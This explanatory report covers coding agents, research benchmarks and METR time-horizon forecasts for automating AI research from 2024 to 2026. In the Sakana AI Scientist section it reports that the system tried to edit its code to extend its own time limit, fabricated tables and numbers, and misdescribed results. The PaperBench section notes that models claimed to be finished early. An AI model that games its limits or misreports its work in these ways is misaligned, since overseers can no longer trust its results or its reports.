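# Agentic coding tools and developers' timelines for automated AI researchers, 2024–2026

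## The plan to have AI systems do AI research

Automating AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. Between 2024 and 2026 it went from a topic for forecasters to a part of company plans, largely because programming tools changed. In 2024 most of these tools completed the line of code a programmer was typing. By 2026 programmers were giving whole jobs to coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can read files, edit code, run it and react to the results without a person involved at each step. Because much of AI research consists of writing and running code, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, used the agents in their own research. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

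A second plan depends on the first. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems far more capable than people, and some developers expect earlier AI systems to do much of the research that would solve the problem. This plan, which we call the alignment bet, can succeed only if capable AI researchers arrive early enough to help, so judging it requires estimating when they will arrive.

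### What AI research consists of

In a small hypothetical project, a team suspects that filtering its training data more strictly would make a model better at coding. Someone has to decide to pursue this question before the others in the queue. Someone then designs a comparison that could answer it and writes the filter and the training code. The team trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and interprets the results. Finally, someone has to decide whether to use the filter on the training data for the next large model.

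Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty AI R&D tasks into six phases. (Epoch is a research institute that studies trends in AI; O*NET is a database economists use to look up the tasks that make up American jobs.) AI can replace people's hours but not chips, so it matters which resources each phase uses. Epoch does not list these resources, and the last column below is this report's rough attempt to identify them.

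| Phase | What happens in it | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue, where to put people and machines | People |
| Design | Turning an idea into a research plan or an engineering specification | People |
| Build | Writing code, assembling datasets | People, until agents take it over |
| Run | Training and testing models, keeping the hardware healthy | Computing power, with people on watch |
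| Analyze | Interpreting experiments, examining models, reading outside work | Both: judgement, and often further test runs |
| Communicate | Passing on findings, feedback and decisions | People |

Before coding agents, Build took much of the time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described hypotheses as quick to form and implementation as slow, and regarded both as crucial. Coding agents therefore speed up a slow phase of the research. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that writing the code and running the experiment now take "almost nothing in human time", though they still use computing power. Agents also run on chips, so handing Build to them replaces a need for people with a need for more computing power.

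Much less of the decision-making has moved to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

This unevenness limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose the data-filter project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on code, and agents do the coding ten times as fast. The project would still take five and a half weeks, and even if coding took no time, it would take five. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. At Anthropic, agents already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest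 to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says computing power is another limit that may become more important.

### Assistance, delegation and autonomy

"AI does research" can describe assistance, delegation or autonomy. In assistance, a researcher does the work and the AI helps, for example by suggesting a function for a data filter or summarising a paper on data quality. In delegation, the researcher gives the AI a defined task ("write the filter, train both models, send me the comparison") and judges the result. An autonomous system would choose the question itself, decide what the result means and move on to the next question.

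Epoch AI's taxonomy rates each task on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI "assists" and the human mostly drives. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Ratings of 1 and 2 therefore describe assistance, and 3 and 4 describe degrees of delegation. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective.

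Each rating applies to a single task, and a system that scored 5 on every coding task but 1 on choosing questions would still not be a researcher. A system may also not need a high score on every task. Epoch points out that AI systems might not need to do some tasks on the list, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, if they can communicate with one another in other ways. They might also make progress in ways very unlike current human research, in which case the list would leave out the tasks that mattered.

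How much the person specifies in advance is a better guide to where delegation ends. Anthropic describes how its employees get less specific instructions as they gain experience. A newcomer gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to devise the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its Claude models can now devise the method when humans supply the goal, but that large gaps remain in their ability to choose goals. Delegation was very advanced in one April 2026 project on an open problem in AI safety. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and Claude agents proposed hypotheses and designed and ran every experiment.

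OpenAI's two targets fall on the same scale of autonomy. The research intern does well-defined research tasks under human direction, which is delegation. The automated AI researcher, the target for 2028, is supposed to carry out whole projects, though still under human supervision.

### Uplift, acceleration and self-improvement

Companies describe the effect of all this with numbers like "4x" and "2x", and the numbers often measure different things.

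Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it, but this depends on what counts as work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises, and warns that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Some of the extra code goes into things nobody would have bothered to build before. An engineer whose agent builds a dashboard in ten minutes may have saved a week of typing but gained much less than a week's worth of value. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) therefore tried to ask separately about "speed" uplift and "value" uplift. Value here means what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable.

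*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes further between measures of AI uplift. Two of them depend on what a company would accept in exchange for giving up AI altogether. If it would be equally happy with staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, AI gives it a fourfold "serial" uplift. If it would be equally happy with four times as many staff, the uplift is fourfold but "parallel", which is worth much less. Estimating how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives a different number again.

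Acceleration is the current rate of progress in model capabilities divided by an earlier rate. Measuring it requires a scale that can compare models from different years. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, work poorly because they can't distinguish between models that have reached the top score. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. If the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the acceleration is 2, whatever the cause. More computing power could produce it without any help from AI researchers.

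Redwood's arithmetic shows how far apart uplift and acceleration can lie. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. Redwood doubted the figure (its own guess was about 1.55) but worked out what a true fourfold serial uplift would do. It assumed that the speed of AI research depends on labour and on computing power for experiments in roughly this way:

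research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If both quadruple, research goes four times as fast. If only the staff get four times as much done, research goes 4^0.55 times as fast, or about 2.15. Research is only part of AI progress. Redwood attributes about two thirds of that progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress would then be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast, so an index that used to gain 10 points a year would gain about 17.5.

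The exponents are guesses. Redwood finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the acceleration between about 1.3 and 2.1. But no reasonable choice of exponents makes the two numbers equal while computing power stays the same.

Anthropic later provided a real example of the gap. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported that staff with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the index scores of the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not add up to an equal speed-up of the company. Under Redwood's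 formula, a true twelvefold serial uplift would produce a nearly threefold acceleration. So either the staff overrate themselves, the formula is wrong, or the newest gains are not yet reflected in the scores.

Recursive self-improvement, which goes beyond both, means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors with little or no human work. A company can have large uplift and real acceleration without it, as long as people still choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. If it did happen, Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power, or how quickly the systems found better ways to use it, would set the pace of AI development, and that humans would mostly oversee and check the work.

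### The origin of the alignment bet

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out an early version of the plan in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the smallest version of a product that is still useful. Humans might not be able to find a complete solution unaided, he argued, so they should instead aim to build one AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that would align more capable ones.

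The argument depends on several claims. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. Nor would it have to be perfectly aligned. It could work without access to the open internet, and it would be useful even if it withheld some of what it knew, provided it sometimes said something helpful. Alignment research in 2022 had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and so money, into progress. The most important claim is that judging an idea is often easier than having one. If people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with trusted AI help, a machine can generate a million and they can pick the best. Leike conceded that this would fail if people could not tell good proposals from bad ones, but added that proposals from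 humans would then face the same problem.

OpenAI had already made this one of three pillars of its alignment work, alongside training AI systems with human feedback and training them to help humans evaluate, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). On 5 July 2023, the company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the same plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher first and then use its help to solve the rest of the problem.

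In the first step, the team would train the system on tasks too hard for humans to grade. To do this, it would use other AI systems to help with the grading, and would study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

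OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. The company also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Because the pledge didn't cover later purchases, that amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

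OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. The 2023 plan was to build an automated AI researcher and solve the problem with its help within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI's present target for building such a researcher is March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

The two targets are comparable because one system could serve for both. If the invented project tested whether a data filter makes a model less likely to deceive its users, rather than better at coding, almost every step would stay the same, including the training code and the chips. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A target date for an automated AI researcher is therefore also a date on which automated alignment work could start in earnest.

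Work on capabilities could also speed up from that date. Leike wrote in 2022 that empirical alignment research looks much like other machine learning research day to day, so by the time an AI system could contribute much to alignment research, it would probably be automating other machine learning research too. He thought that would happen anyway. Which kind of research gains more then depends on what the developer tells the system to work on and how much computing power each kind gets. The 20% pledge had settled the question of computing power in advance for one team. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

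## 2024 to mid-2025: coding agents and the first AI-scientist systems

Developers built the coding agents behind these plans between early 2024 and mid-2025. In the same period, researchers built the first systems meant to take a project from idea to finished paper, and designed benchmarks to measure how well all these systems performed.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make a coding agent, a developer adds an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that treats some of the text as commands. The scaffold first sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as ones for searching files, replacing lines or running a program. The model answers with brief reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

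Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, described an early, openly available agent of this kind, built at Princeton University. Its runs tended to follow the same pattern, which a real bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, can illustrate. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its rule for valid names was the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the `$` also matches just before a final line break. An agent with this bug report might proceed as follows:

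1. It writes a short script that checks a username ending in a line break, and runs it. Django accepts the name, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
2. It searches the project for the username rule and opens the file that contains it.
3. It replaces the `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in both places where the rule occurs.
4. It runs the script again. If Django still accepts the name, that output goes into the model's next input and the agent edits again.
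5. It runs the project's existing tests, to check that the change has broken nothing else, and submits.

Models fix many more bugs when they can run the code. Earlier systems gave the model some relevant files and had it write the whole fix at once. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of a standard set of software bugs that way, and 12.47% inside SWE-agent, which let it run the code.

The design of the tools mattered too. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with an ordinary Linux command line and 18% with tools built for it. One of these tools rejected any edit that would leave the code syntactically invalid, and without that check the score fell to 15%. More than half of the runs on the full set included at least one failed edit, and a failed edit made the agent much less likely to ever get that edit right.

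An agent is also limited by its model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Each file the agent opens and each error message it receives takes up room, and irrelevant text can make the model's answers worse. SWE-agent therefore showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time and shortened all but the last five command outputs to a single line each. Keeping the full history lowered its score from 18% to 15%, and showing whole files lowered it to 12.7%.

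Later agents also use sub-agents to save space in their context windows. The main agent starts a second agent with an empty context, gives it one job (say, finding every place where Django checks usernames), and receives only the answer, so the dozens of files the sub-agent opened never enter the main agent's context. Several sub-agents can also work at once. The main agent relies on their summaries, however, so a sub-agent's mistake can pass into the main work unnoticed.

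### From SWE-agent to Codex

Cognition, a start-up, announced an agent called Devin in March 2024, two months before the SWE-agent paper, and advertised it as an AI software engineer. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, which runs in the programmer's terminal and works on local files. OpenAI followed in May 2025 with Codex, which ran each task on its own isolated computer in the cloud, so a programmer could assign several tasks and review the proposed changes later.

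These products rely on the same loop of acting and reading results, but the models inside the loop changed more than the loop did. Yang and colleagues had kept the model fixed and improved only what surrounded it, whereas AI companies began using reinforcement learning to train models on the work agents do. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to make the choices that led to high scores. Coding suits this method because tests can do the scoring. A company can take a project with a known bug, let the model try to fix it a hundred times, and reward the attempts that pass the tests, without anyone reading them.

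In reinforcement learning, the reward covers the whole run, including decisions about which file to open and what to do after an error. Finished code contains little information about these decisions because it rarely records failed attempts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model behind Codex. Benchmark scores from these years also reflect larger models and better scaffolds, so they cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

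Purpose-built tools may matter less now. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench, the standard set of bugs mentioned above, tested the current models that month with a small agent that gives them only a command line. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had solved over a third fewer tasks with only a command line than with purpose-built tools.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

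SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already resolved. A model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every hidden test, including tests the old code failed and tests it already passed.

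The best model in the original SWE-bench paper solved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-agent reached 12.47% in May 2024. That August, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after software engineers screened 1,699 from the original benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%. Some of the rise from 2% to 81% therefore comes from the switch to a fairer set of tasks. The original benchmark was also narrow, since more than half of its 2,294 tasks come from two projects. By Willison's count, 850 are from Django and 386 from SymPy, an algebra program.

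Progress then slowed. The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault, and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task had not requested.

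Those defective tasks number about 82, or roughly 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already near the ceiling.

Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers in training, because the projects and their fixes are public. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only the ID number of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description of the bug and the exact change from `$` to `\Z`.

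OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Pro were also broken. Verified is still in use, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

None of this invalidates the early gains. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.31% to 12.47% with no change in the model or its training data, so leaked answers cannot explain the increase. The last few points gained before February 2026 are much harder to interpret.

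### Research engineering at longer time budgets

Fixing a clearly described bug is a small part of AI research. METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 in an attempt to test agents on work closer to that research. It has seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks, which METR also gave to human experts so that it could compare people and agents with the same amount of time. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the humans overtook them when both had longer.

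This crossover mattered to forecasts because a different time budget could reverse the conclusion. Research projects take weeks or months, and the agents fell behind human experts well before that, even though the two-hour results alone could suggest that AI systems had already passed experts at research engineering. A company can get an automated researcher by paying for more hours if an agent's work keeps improving the longer it runs, but it needs a better model if the work stops improving after an hour or two. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast the crossover is moving towards longer tasks. METR took this up in 2025 by measuring time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

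Given the crossover, an agent that outperforms an expert over two hours is useful in the meantime if someone can divide a project into two-hour pieces and combine the results. The person who delegates this way still does a good deal of the research.

SWE-agent had shown a similar pattern on smaller tasks. Its successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its failed runs averaged 21. Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not help much.

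*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests a longer task. An agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and has to write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's results, without looking at the original authors' code. A fresh computer then runs the submission, so that the agent can't just type in the published numbers.

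Grading was the hard part. For each paper, the team worked with one of its authors for several weeks on a rubric that breaks the replication down into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Some cover whether the code for an experiment looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Each requirement passes or fails, and a weighted average gives the final score. Since a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, the team used a language model after checking it against human grades. It was fairly accurate (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect), though less so than an expert.

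Within a 12-hour limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Four other models scored below 10%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming either to have finished or to have met a problem it couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. Changing the scaffold alone reversed the order of these two models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

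PaperBench also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. During a 36-hour run, o1 started ahead, made little progress after the first hour, and fell behind the humans after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it sets their best attempts against o1's average and they could use AI assistants. Even so, o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it, with plenty of time left.

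These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends tests of reproducing published work to other sciences, and by 2026 researchers had also begun to try agents on questions with no published answers.

On most RE-Bench tasks, as Starace and colleagues point out, the agent has a scoring function that measures exactly how well it is doing. PaperBench hides its rubric, which puts the agent closer to a researcher's position because it has to work out for itself what a good replication would contain.

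### Sakana's AI Scientist

In August 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI went much further with a system that *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery.

A person first supplies a template, which contains working code for a small experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and one or two simple ideas as examples. The system then goes through these stages:

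- **Ideas.** A language model proposes about 50 more ideas, each with a plan for an experiment. It searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas too similar to existing work.
- **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs it. If the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four more tries. After each result it takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
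- **Writing.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes, then looks for references and corrects formatting errors.
- **Review.** Another language model scores the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10–15 per paper, but it varied a lot with the model. Across three research topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 154 ideas into 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each, while GPT-4o turned the same number of ideas into 45 papers for about $900, or $20 each. Claude's papers were the best, but the automated reviewer gave them average scores of only 3.4 to 4.1, depending on the topic. Papers that NeurIPS accepts average around 6.

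Lu and colleagues openly reported the system's flaws. In one paper they examined closely, the system described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". An early version sometimes made up an entire table of results. Some experiments on language models looked successful only because information about later text had leaked into the input. When an experiment ran over its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it works, and recommended treating its papers as hints for people to follow up.

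An outside test was less favorable. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the system a topic from their own field, how to make recommendation algorithms use less energy. They had expected to type in a prompt but first had to write the experimental code in a special format. Five of the 12 experiments then failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy used more computing power and reported better accuracy instead. The system labelled several well-known techniques as novel, including micro-batching (updating a model on small groups of examples). The papers it wrote cited a median of five works, several contained invented numbers, and some still had placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

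Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They were still impressed that each one had cost $6–15 and taken 3.5 hours of human time, and thought a reviewer who only skimmed the papers might not notice that a machine had written them.

Version 2, from April 2025, can work without a template. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later journal paper on both versions, explains that version 2 writes its own starting code and then uses a tree search. While the first version worked through a list of experiments in order, version 2 tries several variants of the code and builds on the ones that work best. It does this first to get a basic experiment running, then to tune its settings, then to carry out the main research plan, and finally to remove parts of the method one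 by one to see which matter.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers generated by version 2 to a 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects disappointing results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand.

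This was the first paper written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review at such a workshop, but it is weak evidence of general ability. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical human papers would have been accepted. Yamada and colleagues submitted three and had one accepted. They had picked the three by hand from a larger number, checking that the topic fitted, the code was correct and the formatting was in order. No human edited the papers. The team judged that none of the three would have been good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

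By 2026 the AI Scientist was one of several such systems. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), for instance, compares both of its versions with two competitors. Yamada and colleagues report that the system's papers improve with newer underlying models and more computing power per paper. They measured this by the scores from their own automated reviewer, so the claim depends on how good that reviewer is.

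### AlphaEvolve

In the same period, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced something more useful by taking on a much smaller task, without choosing research questions or writing papers. A person describes a problem and provides a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that measures how good each proposed solution is.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's search loop. The system draws programs from a database and prompts language models to modify them. An evaluator runs and scores the new programs, only the best ones that also work correctly go back into the database, and the loop repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator selecting which programs survive. The system also keeps some variety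 in the database so that the search doesn't end up with many versions of the same idea.

Most of the proposals can be bad, because a bad proposal wastes only the computing power used to generate and test it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one important routine in the training of Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The routine must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up had a small effect on the total, as Amdahl's law again predicts. The system also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. In mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20%.

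The 1% saving is a one-time gain and is small compared with the overall pace of AI progress. But it was measured in the training of a leading AI model, and the system that found it runs on models from the same family. The work took days of automated experiments, while experts would have needed weeks.

Google announced a preview of AlphaEvolve for its cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers now regularly use it when designing the company's AI chips, and Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google's claims about its own product.

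### Work that a program can score and work that people must judge

AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist both used language models to propose ideas and write code. Their results differed mainly because AlphaEvolve's output was easier to evaluate. Researchers can measure whether one program runs faster than another, but so far they can't measure whether a paper asks a good question, tests it properly and draws the right conclusion.

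An automatic score lets a system search through thousands of attempts and keep the best, and it also supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. AI systems should therefore improve fastest at the parts of research that can be scored automatically, such as making code faster or fixing bugs that have tests, and more slowly at choosing questions and interpreting results. A high score on a coding task is poor evidence that a system can choose good questions or interpret results well.

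The boundary can move, because people can sometimes turn a judgement into a score. PaperBench did this for replication, which took several weeks per paper. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort to find the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. In those projects, much of the scientific thinking went into writing the evaluator. Even a carefully made score can be wrong, as happened with SWE-bench Verified even though three experts had checked every task.

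A second way to move the boundary is to have another AI system do the judging. The alignment bet depends heavily on people or AI systems being able to pick out the good proposals, and the AI Scientist's automated reviewer is early evidence of how hard that is. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to a major conference in 2025 and found it about as accurate overall as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

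But the automated reviewer made different mistakes from human reviewers. It recommended 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% in a 2021 experiment with two groups of human reviewers. The humans missed more of the good papers, 52% compared with the automated reviewer's 17%.

The automated reviewer often accepts bad papers, which is a more damaging mistake than rejecting good ones when there are many machine-written proposals to screen. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 41 good papers and 494 bad ones, so only 8% of its selection would be good. Human reviewers would accept 24 good papers and about 160 bad ones, or 13% good. The real rates for machine-written papers could differ, and a conference's decision is itself an unreliable guide to quality. With either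 set of reviewers, most of the accepted papers would be bad, and someone would still have to sort through them.

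## 2025: measured task horizons and what they project

To turn results like those from RE-Bench into forecasts, METR needed a single scale for very different models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to agents that work for hours. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced one based on human time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

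Their chart became famous outside AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the highest score and Wall Street investors studying the curve for signs of a slowdown. METR also uses the horizon to judge risk. It put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and considered the model a low-risk step towards automated AI research.

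### How METR measures a time horizon

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Speeding up a trading-strategy testing program thirtyfold takes eight hours.

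METR got most of these times by having people do the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff timed the shortest tasks. Together they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. For the RE-Bench research engineering tasks, it set the length at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if the agent matched the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

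Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

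The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Together they also give the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an invented model attempts five tasks eight times each, and all five tasks count equally:

| Task length | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
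|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 100% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 75% | 84% |
| 64 minutes | 5 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 17 hours | 1 | 13% | 10% |

The best fit is h = 93 minutes and β = 0.92. The 80% horizon is therefore 93 × (1/4)^(1/0.92), or about 21 minutes. Both times are points on the fitted curve, and the model never attempted a task of either length.

This means a model can do worse and get a longer 80% horizon. If the model's one success on the 17-hour task had been a failure, the best fit would be a steeper curve with a 50% horizon of 77 minutes, and the 80% horizon would rise to 23 minutes. The same thing can happen with METR's real data. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit both ends separately.

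### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Later that month, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release, and METR measured the last two models later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
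| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | outside the reliable range |

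The growth is too large for noise to explain. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times GPT-4's, and their intervals are far apart. Differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's David Rein wrote of the newer result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The noise grew because METR was running out of tasks that were hard for the models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. In February, METR (2026) called even this larger set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements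 above 16 hours are unreliable.

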